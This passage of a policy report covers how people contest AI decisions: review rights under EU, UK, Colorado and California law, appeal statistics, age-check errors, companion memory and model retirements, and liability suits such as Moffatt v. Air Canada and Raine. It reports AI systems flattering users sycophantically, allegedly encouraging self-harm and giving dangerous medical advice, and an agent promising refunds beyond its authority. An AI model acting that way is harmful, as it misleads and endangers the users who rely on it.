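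The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only technical choices such as the random starting point, and 65 refuse Omar while 35 approve him. Either 35 or 65 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model chosen at random had at least a 35% chance of being wrong about him. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares.

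This shows that Omar's result depended on an arbitrary choice, but not that the refusal was wrong, since most of the models also produce a refusal. Disagreement among the models is a strong reason for a person to examine the case, but a weaker reason than the other two to reverse the decision. A retailer can test Robin in a similar way by sending it the same request 20 times. If Robin approves the request seven times and refuses it 13 times, at least seven of the answers are wrong, and staff should decide the case themselves.

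The framework has limits for customer service. It tests a decision against the company's own principles, so Denise could not use it to argue that 30 days is too short. It also assumes that the company wants to correct its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many disputes are adversarial but do not settle who should supply the evidence or who should mediate.

### Rights to reasons and review

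None of the laws in the table gives everyone a complete appeal.

| Law | Which decisions | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Yes |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most high-risk systems in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
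| UK, after the 2025 act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Adverse decisions in listed fields that the software materially influenced | A description of the decision and the software's role | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| California's privacy rules | Decisions in listed fields in which software replaces human judgment | The logic and how it led to the outcome, on request | Often, if the company chooses an appeal over an opt-out |

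Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. The regulation gives few details of how contesting should work. The decision on Denise's $180 refund is probably not serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

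The EU's Court of Justice broadened Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

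The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. According to both 2026 papers, such counterfactual explanations are insufficient for contesting many decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports broader rights, including the right to test alternative data and to learn how much the results of equally good models differ. The right to state a point of view clearly supports submitting new evidence. The other claims are more speculative, because neither ruling required a company to let people query its model or to train additional models.

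Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation when a company bases a significant decision about someone on a high-risk system and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It gives no right to a review or a reversal. Article 86 lies outside the chapter that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which the Omnibus delayed until December 2, 2027. A company could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right until then.

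The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. Under its rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, companies can make most significant decisions automatically without meeting any of the GDPR's three conditions. Tight limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must still tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

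### Colorado's five conditions

Colorado's SB 26-189 defines meaningful human review in more detail than the GDPR does. According to the text from the Colorado General Assembly, the company must designate a reviewer who:

- has authority to approve, change or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in how to conduct the review
- does not default to the system's output
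- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors

If Denise's case were about a loan in Colorado, a reviewer who saw only a one-line summary would fail at least the second condition. The statute does not explicitly require that the reviewer be someone other than the person who made the original decision, or that the applicant's arguments be answered in writing.

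The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because a reviewer who agrees with the software may not have thought carefully about the case. A company can record which documents the reviewer opened, how long the review took and how often reviewers reverse decisions. A reversal rate near zero would be suspicious if separate checks had found errors.

Similar records matter when a company disputes whether the law covers a decision. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Colorado's attorney general adopted final rules on November 19 that keep the presumption that a score or recommendation influenced a decision if the company reviewed it before deciding. Staney, who writes about hiring, advises employers that want to rebut this presumption to have evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had and whether the recruiter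 could disagree.

The company must send its explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision. The applicant can also ask for the name, version and developer of the software, and for the types and sources of personal data the software used. The statute guarantees the reviewer access to the main factors behind the output, but does not expressly require the company to give them to the applicant. US credit law partly fills this gap for loans by requiring lenders to give their main reasons for a refusal.

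An applicant can correct inaccurate personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. Omar could correct the salary on record but could not directly demand a higher score. The right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define, so a lender might argue that it cannot afford to review every small loan. If a lender breaks the law, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to fix the violation before taking action. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this rule will expire in 2030.

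In August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that supplied some of the missing procedure. They would have given companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 to finish the review, and required them to pause the adverse outcome where possible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A pause would help someone about to lose insurance, but not someone waiting for a first loan. A company that could not explain how its software influenced a decision would not have complied, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The attorney general revised the draft in October, so the final rules may differ on these details.

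Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules came out, and suggested as a fallback phasing in the duties, starting with the most important, such as meaningful human review.

### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules normally let people opt out of automated decision-making before it happens. A company usually doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the software's output and consider any information the person submits, and the company must explain how to appeal.

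Most companies will probably find an appeal cheaper than an opt-out, which requires a second process for everyone who wants it. An appeal takes staff time only when someone complains. People who distrust the software from the start can opt out, but to appeal, a person must notice a bad decision and object to it. For some hiring and admissions decisions, a company does not have to offer either if its software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

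### Why appeals correct few errors

Suppose Robin refuses 10,000 refunds, 500 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused customers (50 people) appeal and 60% of them win, the retailer corrects 30 of its 500 errors, or 6%.

The share of errors corrected is the appeal rate times the success rate. With a 10% appeal rate and a 60% success rate, that share is 6%. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 10%, because 90% of the people affected would still never appeal. If everyone appealed to the original reviewers, it would be 60%. A company with a low appeal rate therefore corrects more errors by finding the people who didn't appeal than by improving its reviewers.

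Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, although people as well as software make those decisions. KFF, a health policy research organization, reported in 2025 that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests for advance approval that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed, which is just under 10% of all refusals. For plans sold on HealthCare.gov, KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the refusals on appeal.

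A high reversal rate does not show that most refusals were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some succeed by sending a document that was missing the first time. A low rate could mean that the original decisions were accurate or that reviewers defer to them. To tell the difference, a company has to check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

Some people are less likely to appeal than others. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Avenancio-León and Howard examined property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where homeowners can challenge the official valuation of their homes. They found that appeals made an existing inequality worse, because minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically got smaller reductions when they won.

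The same could happen to Robin's customers even if the original errors were evenly spread. Suppose two groups each receive 250 wrong refusals, and 16% of one group appeals but only 4% of the other. If 60% of appeals succeed in both groups, the retailer corrects 24 errors for the first group and six for the second. A matched-pair audit of Robin's decisions would not detect this difference, because it arises after the decisions are made.

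Appeals correct far more errors when staff use each successful appeal to find similar cases. Suppose 200 of the 500 errors happened because the search missed the page on faulty goods. On average, 12 of those 200 customers would win an appeal, but staff need only one successful appeal to discover the fault. If they then found and corrected all 200 cases in the log, and individual appeals corrected 6% of the other 300 errors, the number of corrected errors would rise from 30 to 218, or about 44% of the 500.

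### Can an AI system hear the first appeal?

An AI system can make an appeal faster and cheaper, but it should not be able to make the final decision. The European and UK rules entitle people to human intervention in the decisions they cover, California's exception requires a human reviewer, and Colorado's definition requires an individual. None of these rules covers Denise's refund, so Alder & Finch could legally have an AI system decide her appeal.

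A second system that uses the same search will find the same 30-day rule, even if it runs on a different model. Customers may also give up after a second automated refusal, so an AI stage could reduce the number of errors that reach a human reviewer.

A safer arrangement lets the AI system grant an appeal but not reject one. It could refund Denise at once if it found the faulty goods rule, subject to the usual spending limits. Otherwise, it would pass her case to a person without making her appeal again.

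A second system could also recheck every refusal without waiting for an appeal. If it corrected 40% of Robin's 500 errors, 200 customers would get their refunds, compared with 30 through appeals alone. It would also reverse some correct refusals. If it reversed 1% of the 9,500, the retailer would pay 95 refunds it didn't owe. That may be worthwhile when the amounts are small.

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that people be involved only on appeal. This would save a lot of staff time, but at the rates in Robin's example, it would leave 470 of the 500 errors in place. It makes more sense where nearly everyone affected by a mistake notices it and objects.

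According to MultiState, Colorado's August draft would have barred human reviewers from using automated decision-making technology for help. But the statute's definition of that term excludes tools that only summarize, organize or translate information for human review. A reviewer could therefore still have started with a misleading AI summary, although they would also have had to consider the primary evidence.

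### When the output is advice

Someone who uses an AI adviser usually has no decision to appeal, so most of the rights described above do not apply. The *SCHUFA* ruling may help when another company relies on the adviser's output. For example, if an adviser rates how large a mortgage someone can afford and a lender draws strongly on that rating, the rating itself may count as a decision. The ruling does not protect users who act on the advice themselves.

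Users can still contest advice by correcting the facts behind it. In the EU and the UK, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected whether or not a company has used it in a decision. A user who finds that the adviser has recorded the wrong retirement age can have it changed and ask for new advice.

Contesting a decision can also mean showing that general advice does not fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a health model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. To challenge the prediction, he has to know why the model linked his diet to fatigue and why that link does not hold for someone with his condition. Many users would need a doctor's help to understand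 this.

Arguing with an AI adviser is a poor way to find out who is right, because a sycophantic model may change its answer just because the user insists. It is better to ask the user for any new facts, run the question again in a fresh conversation, and send important disagreements to a qualified person. That person should see the user's original question and the adviser's sources before its recommendation.

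The company also has to contact people who never complained. If one user discovers that a pension adviser has been quoting the wrong penalty for early withdrawal, the company can use the log to identify everyone else who received the same figure. Correcting the figure quickly will help those who have not yet acted on it, but those who have already withdrawn their money may need compensation.

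## Complaints by companion users

People who complain about a companion usually want the company to change or restore something rather than pay them. An adult may want to stop being treated as a child. Others may want to get back into a suspended account, remove something false or painful from the companion's memory, or have the old companion back after an update. Companies have the clearest procedures for age errors, because laws protecting minors push them to check ages. Users whose companion changes overnight can often do little except leave. The general rights to contest an automated decision apply only if the decision affects the user seriously enough, and a company would probably argue that losing a companion doesn't qualify.

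### How a service guesses a user's age

ChatGPT first predicts a user's age from their behavior. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the signals may include the topics a user discusses, the times of day they log on and how long the account has existed. The software can classify someone as a minor even if they gave an adult's date of birth, and it can change its prediction later. OpenAI says the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate on its help page.

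A small error rate can affect many adults. Suppose a companion platform has a million accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its software flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults as underage. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people flagged would be adults.

Facial age estimation is a separate check in which the user takes a live selfie and software trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates how old the face looks. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that tests such software, reported an average error of 3.1 years on a set of visa photos, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces.

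An average error of three years matters most near the age limit. If errors of that size followed a bell curve centered on the true age, software that admitted everyone it judged to be 18 or older would admit about 40% of 17-year-olds and reject about 30% of 20-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 would cut the share of 17-year-olds admitted to 2%, but it would also reject 90% of 20-year-olds and 10% of 30-year-olds. Newer software may do better, and accuracy may differ between phone selfies and visa photos. Still, a service that wants to keep out nearly all minors has to give young adults another way to prove their age.

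The other way to prove age is usually to show a government ID. The software reads the date of birth and compares the photo on the ID with a selfie.

### Correcting a wrong age

The cost of an error depends on what the company does to accounts it suspects of belonging to minors.

| Service | What happens to a suspected minor | How an adult can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The account stays open with teen protections | A selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country |
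| Claude | Anthropic disables the account | A selfie, an ID or a digital ID app |
| Character.AI | The user loses open-ended chat | A check by an outside company |

ChatGPT users can see their age category in the account settings. Persona, a company that verifies age with a selfie or ID, deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes OpenAI only age-related information. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Some accounts can't use this check, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* indicates that users who fail it too many times must contact support. A failed check may leave teen protections in place on an adult's account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults object less to the extra step than to handing over more personal details because software misjudged them.

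Italy requires age checks, and OpenAI deactivates accounts that miss the deadline. Users can recover their accounts through a check by Stripe, but this doesn't change their age category. An adult with teen protections then has to complete a check by Persona as well.

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025 (Nolan, 2025, in Fortune). That month, PiunikaWeb (2025) described adults who were warned that they would lose chat but could not find the option to verify their age. A gradual rollout may explain the missing option, but the company should have made it available before sending the warnings.

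Anthropic does not market its assistant Claude as a companion, though some people use it for emotional support. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* lists three ways to verify age through Yoti, one of which needs no ID. *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users, describes how the two main methods, a selfie and an ID, can both fail the same person. Anthropic paused Seamus's account in May, the selfie check never recognized Seamus's face, and Seamus did not yet have an ID. Seamus had regained access by late November, after getting a state ID and using Yoti's app, which offered a test based on reading words aloud. This is one person's unverified account, and Seamus gives no age, so Anthropic may have been right to pause the account. But it shows why a company should test its appeal process with disabled users.

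New York's ban on certain chatbot features for minors also requires companies to offer more than one age-check method, at least one of which must work without government ID or keep the user anonymous. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, explains that until the state issues rules on age checks, a company can accept a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor. If the only method without ID is a selfie, someone in Seamus's position could still be stuck. The attorney general's complaint portal is for unsafe chatbot interactions, according to LaCasse, so it does not obviously cover an adult wrongly denied features.

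Errors about a user's age can also start outside the companion app. From January 2027, phones and app stores will send age signals to apps in California. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the law treats a company that receives a signal as knowing the user's age range. An adult with the wrong birth date on a phone account may have to correct it there, or every new app will receive the same error. The law lets a company rely on clear and convincing information of its own instead of the signal, so the company could accept a verified ID.

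European users can also use their right under the GDPR to have a predicted age corrected, because it is personal data. This claim is stronger than most disputes about what software has inferred, because a date of birth is easy to prove.

### Suspended accounts and the Digital Services Act

A suspended user needs to save their conversations as well as get the decision reversed. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, people who cannot sign in can request their data through a privacy portal. When a personal Claude account closes, the user may get an emailed download link that expires after 24 hours, and Anthropic cannot resend the export once it has deleted the data. Someone who spends a week contesting the suspension could therefore lose their chats even if the account is restored.

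The EU's Digital Services Act has a much fuller complaints procedure, but it probably does not cover most private companions. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must let users challenge decisions to remove content or suspend accounts for illegal content or a breach of the terms. Users have at least six months to complain, and the platform cannot decide complaints by automated means alone. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, which charges them little or nothing and should normally decide within 90 days. The body's decision does not bind the platform.

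The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. A one-to-one conversation with Milo, the fictional companion, doesn't do this. A site where users publish characters for others to talk to is more likely to qualify, at least for that part of the service. If the site removed a character for breaking its rules, the character's creator could use the procedure, but someone who only missed the character or disliked a change to the underlying model could not.

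The Act also requires hosting services, a broader category than online platforms, to give reasons for suspending an account. A companion service that stores users' chats and characters might count as a hosting service, but the Act was written for services that carry users' content, not for software that writes part of the conversation. Classifying ChatGPT's search feature as a very large search engine would not make the complaints procedure apply either, because it covers only online platforms.

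### Correcting what a companion remembers

Suppose Milo, a companion, tells a user that her sister no longer speaks to her, although the two made up months ago. The user corrects Milo, and it apologizes. Milo may still repeat the mistake, because the software may hold the old fact in a stored memory, in a summary of earlier chats and in the chats themselves. If the user deletes the memory but leaves the chats, the software may recreate it.

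Users' control over these layers varies. Replika lets users edit a list of remembered facts. ChatGPT lets users view and delete saved memories, and they can separately stop it from drawing on past chats. OpenAI explained in 2025 that deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, so users have to delete both to remove a fact completely. Pi's *How do I copy, export, or share a conversation safely?* explains how users can download their whole chat history, which helps them find where a mistake began. Users can check whether a correction worked by starting a new conversation and asking about the subject in several ways.

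The GDPR also gives users rights that do not depend on the app's settings. They can demand a copy of their data, have false data corrected and add a statement to incomplete data, and the company normally has a month to answer. The right to correction works well for facts, such as details about a user's sister, but is weaker for inferences such as "gets jealous easily". The company may say that this is a prediction and not a fact, though the user can still add their own account.

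A user may also want a companion to forget something true, such as a miscarriage that Milo mentions every spring. In that case, the user needs the memory deleted, not corrected. A company usually needs explicit consent to process health data, and if the user withdraws it, the company must generally delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Those grounds include legal claims and duties to keep records, such as California's rule on conversations before a child's serious self-harm. A company that has to keep such a record can still stop the companion from using it. California residents also have the right to have their data corrected or deleted by companies covered by the state's privacy law, which normally have 45 days to respond.

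Correcting a stored memory is much easier than correcting something a model learned in training. In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that OpenAI had said it could not correct a public figure's date of birth in ChatGPT's answers and could only block information about that person.

### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, a feature it had advertised and many subscribers had paid for. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Users reported that their companions had become cold or seemed like strangers. In late March, the company restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February 1.

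In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied how users reacted to the update. Users who felt that their companion's identity had ended were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Further experiments supported this explanation. The finding matters for complaints because many users felt they had lost someone when the company removed a single feature.

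OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. After protests, it restored the older model to paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

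Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some users had built their work around the model, while others described it as a friend. Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn private grief into a protest about users' rights. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common the distress was or how long it lasted.

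### Are users owed notice, a transition or an export?

In the EU, the Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives some protection to consumers of paid services and of many free ones that collect personal data. Unless a change is needed to keep a continuing service in working order, the company can make it only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. If the change harms the user's access or use in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the user has 30 days to cancel free of charge. This right to cancel does not apply if the company lets the user keep the old version at no extra cost.

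Removing erotic role-play from a companion marketed for it could well meet that test. A new model with a colder manner is harder to judge, because the company could say it had improved the service. Either way, the user can end the contract and get a refund for the unused part of a subscription, but cannot make the company run the old model. American law has no comparable general rule, and terms of service usually let the company change or end the product, although regulators can act against broken promises.

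Export is easier to claim because the GDPR entitles people to a machine-readable copy of data they provided, if the company processes it by automated means under a contract or with consent. This right covers the user's own messages more clearly than the companion's replies or the software's inferences. Another service can load the export as memory, but a different model will answer differently, even if the export is complete. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, Banks (2024) surveyed 58 of its users. Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief, and some tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. An export that includes the character's description and settings would make recreating a companion easier.

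### Who gets the chats when a companion company is sold

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how continuity and privacy can conflict. In October 2026, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform would close unless a suitable buyer appeared, and reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts. It said only that the company intended to warn subscribers before changing paid features.

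A buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, has since bid over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. An adult the software has wrongly classed as a minor could therefore lose all three, and the announcement doesn't mention a final chance to correct the error before the transfer.

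Other users object to the transfer itself. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of private chats, including conversations about self-harm with "therapist" characters. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor deletion requests. The company replies that the buyer is committed to its privacy standards and will run the platform rather than trade in data. The court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and could make those standards binding as a condition of approval. Without such a condition, a user who wants the chats erased has good reason to ask before the sale closes, which the company expects around December 31. Erasing them this way means deleting the account, which also ends the user's relationship with the companion.

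### The case for letting companies change companions

A company must be able to stop a dangerous behavior at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. A rule requiring 30 days' notice would have kept the update running for a month. Users' protests are also a poor guide to safety, since people tend to rate sycophantic answers more highly, and the users most upset by a change may be those the old version was harming. Sometimes the law may force a company to shut a chatbot down. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, notes that penalties under that law could include shutting a chatbot down and destroying data.

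These arguments justify removing a harmful feature quickly, but not retiring a whole companion without warning for commercial reasons. OpenAI presented the August 2025 removal mainly as a way to simplify ChatGPT. Even in an emergency, a company can explain what it changed and let users export their chat history.

The way a companion is shut down may matter too. Knox and colleagues count it as a harm when users end up worse off than they would have been with a more responsibly designed companion, which would include avoidable distress at a shutdown. They point to Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Some children were distressed when a neglected pet died, but some well-kept pets grew up, found a partner and moved away. Nobody has shown that a scripted goodbye would comfort an adult who has confided in Milo for two years. A goodbye in which Milo begged the user to follow it to a paid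 replacement would be another form of pressure to stay.

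## Liability and compensation for harm

When a complaint fails, a user can dispute the card payment, go to an ombudsman or sue. The deployer usually pays for a service agent's mistake, because the customer dealt with the deployer. Suits over companions and advice mostly target companies such as OpenAI that both develop the model and offer it to users. The two best-known companion cases have produced a confidential settlement and some procedural rulings, but no finding that a chatbot caused a death.

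### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The leading decision on a service agent's false statement is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

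Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for a partial refund on November 17. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

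Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | It contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| The airline was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
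| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Customers need not check one part of a website against another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for full fare |

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88 on the tribunal's own figures, but it made two $10 addition errors.

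The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other academic lawyers, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also did not decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its terms without producing them.

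Nobody in the case had to work out whether the model, the prompt or a retrieved document caused the error. Denise, the customer with the broken coffee machine, would have an even simpler claim against Alder & Finch. She would only need to prove that the machine was faulty and that the retailer had promised refunds for a year, so Robin's reasons for refusing would hardly matter.

A California statute, AB 316, rules out a version of Air Canada's argument. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm had another cause or that nobody could have foreseen it.

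An agent may promise something it has no authority to give, such as a $400 refund when its limit is $200. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract for a company even if no employee reviews the contract. The company might therefore have to keep the agent's promise, though a customer who knew it was a mistake would struggle to enforce it.

### The Garcia and Raine cases

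Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the alleged defects lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

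That ruling assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as rulings at this stage do, and the allegations never went to trial. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy, reporting for CNN, adds that the settlement included Google and the company's two founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The terms were not immediately available.

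Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company blamed misuse of ChatGPT and cited terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent.

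The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lawyers only six months later, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The law group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

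Some of the newer suits concern advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

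### Defect, negligence and deception

| Theory | What the plaintiff must usually prove | Typical allegation about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Product defect | An unsafe design or a missing warning caused the harm; carelessness is not always required | The company could have made the chatbot end conversations about self-harm |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm | The company released the chatbot without adequate testing |
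| Deception | The company misled consumers about something important | The company called the chatbot safe when it knew of dangers |

According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), plaintiffs prefer to call a chatbot a product because that lets them use a well-developed and often punishing body of law. Companies would rather call it a service or a form of speech.

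Causation may be the hardest part of a suicide case to prove, under any legal theory that requires it. The user may have been ill before the first conversation, and the company can point to every time the chatbot recommended a helpline. A full transcript helps a family show what the chatbot said, but not what the user would have done without the chatbot.

Liability is also harder to settle when the harm is to a third person. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

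### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated, but each filed a separate suit in their own state's courts, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another.

The states rely on consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and misled the public about its safety. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and orders to change ChatGPT. Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models, which has little to do with compensating people harmed by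 ChatGPT.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and that "no system can be perfect". Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which gives the states reason to think such cases can pay.

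### What each route costs and whom it reaches

| Route | Cost to the user | Possible result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card dispute | Usually free | The purchase price | No compensation for other harm |
| Small claims | A modest fee and the user's time | Money, up to a cap | Too small for serious injuries |
| Ombudsman | Usually free | Often a decision that binds the company | Covers only certain industries |
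| Suit under California's SB 243 | Legal fees, recoverable after a win | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The user must show an injury |
| Suit under California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | Legal fees, recoverable after a win | Actual damages | Children only, with minimum levels of harm |
| Attorney general | Free | Penalties, court orders and sometimes repayment | The user cannot make the state act |

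A card dispute is the easiest route for Denise. If her bank accepts that the machine was faulty, it can take the $180 back from the retailer without considering the AI's role. Small claims courts can award more, up to $12,500 for an individual in California, but they take longer. Moffatt won almost 15 months after applying for the refund.

Ombudsmen are most useful for financial advice. In the UK, customers can take a complaint about a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The scheme would normally cover a bank's AI adviser, but probably not a general chatbot that gave the same bad advice, because the chatbot's provider is not a regulated financial firm.

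### Suing a companion company in California

SB 243, California's first companion law, lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The minimum matters because a user's loss can be hard to value in dollars. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention to the possibility of large damages claims. If Milo, the fictional companion, injured 2,000 users by misleading them into thinking it was human, the minimum damages would total $2 million at one violation each.

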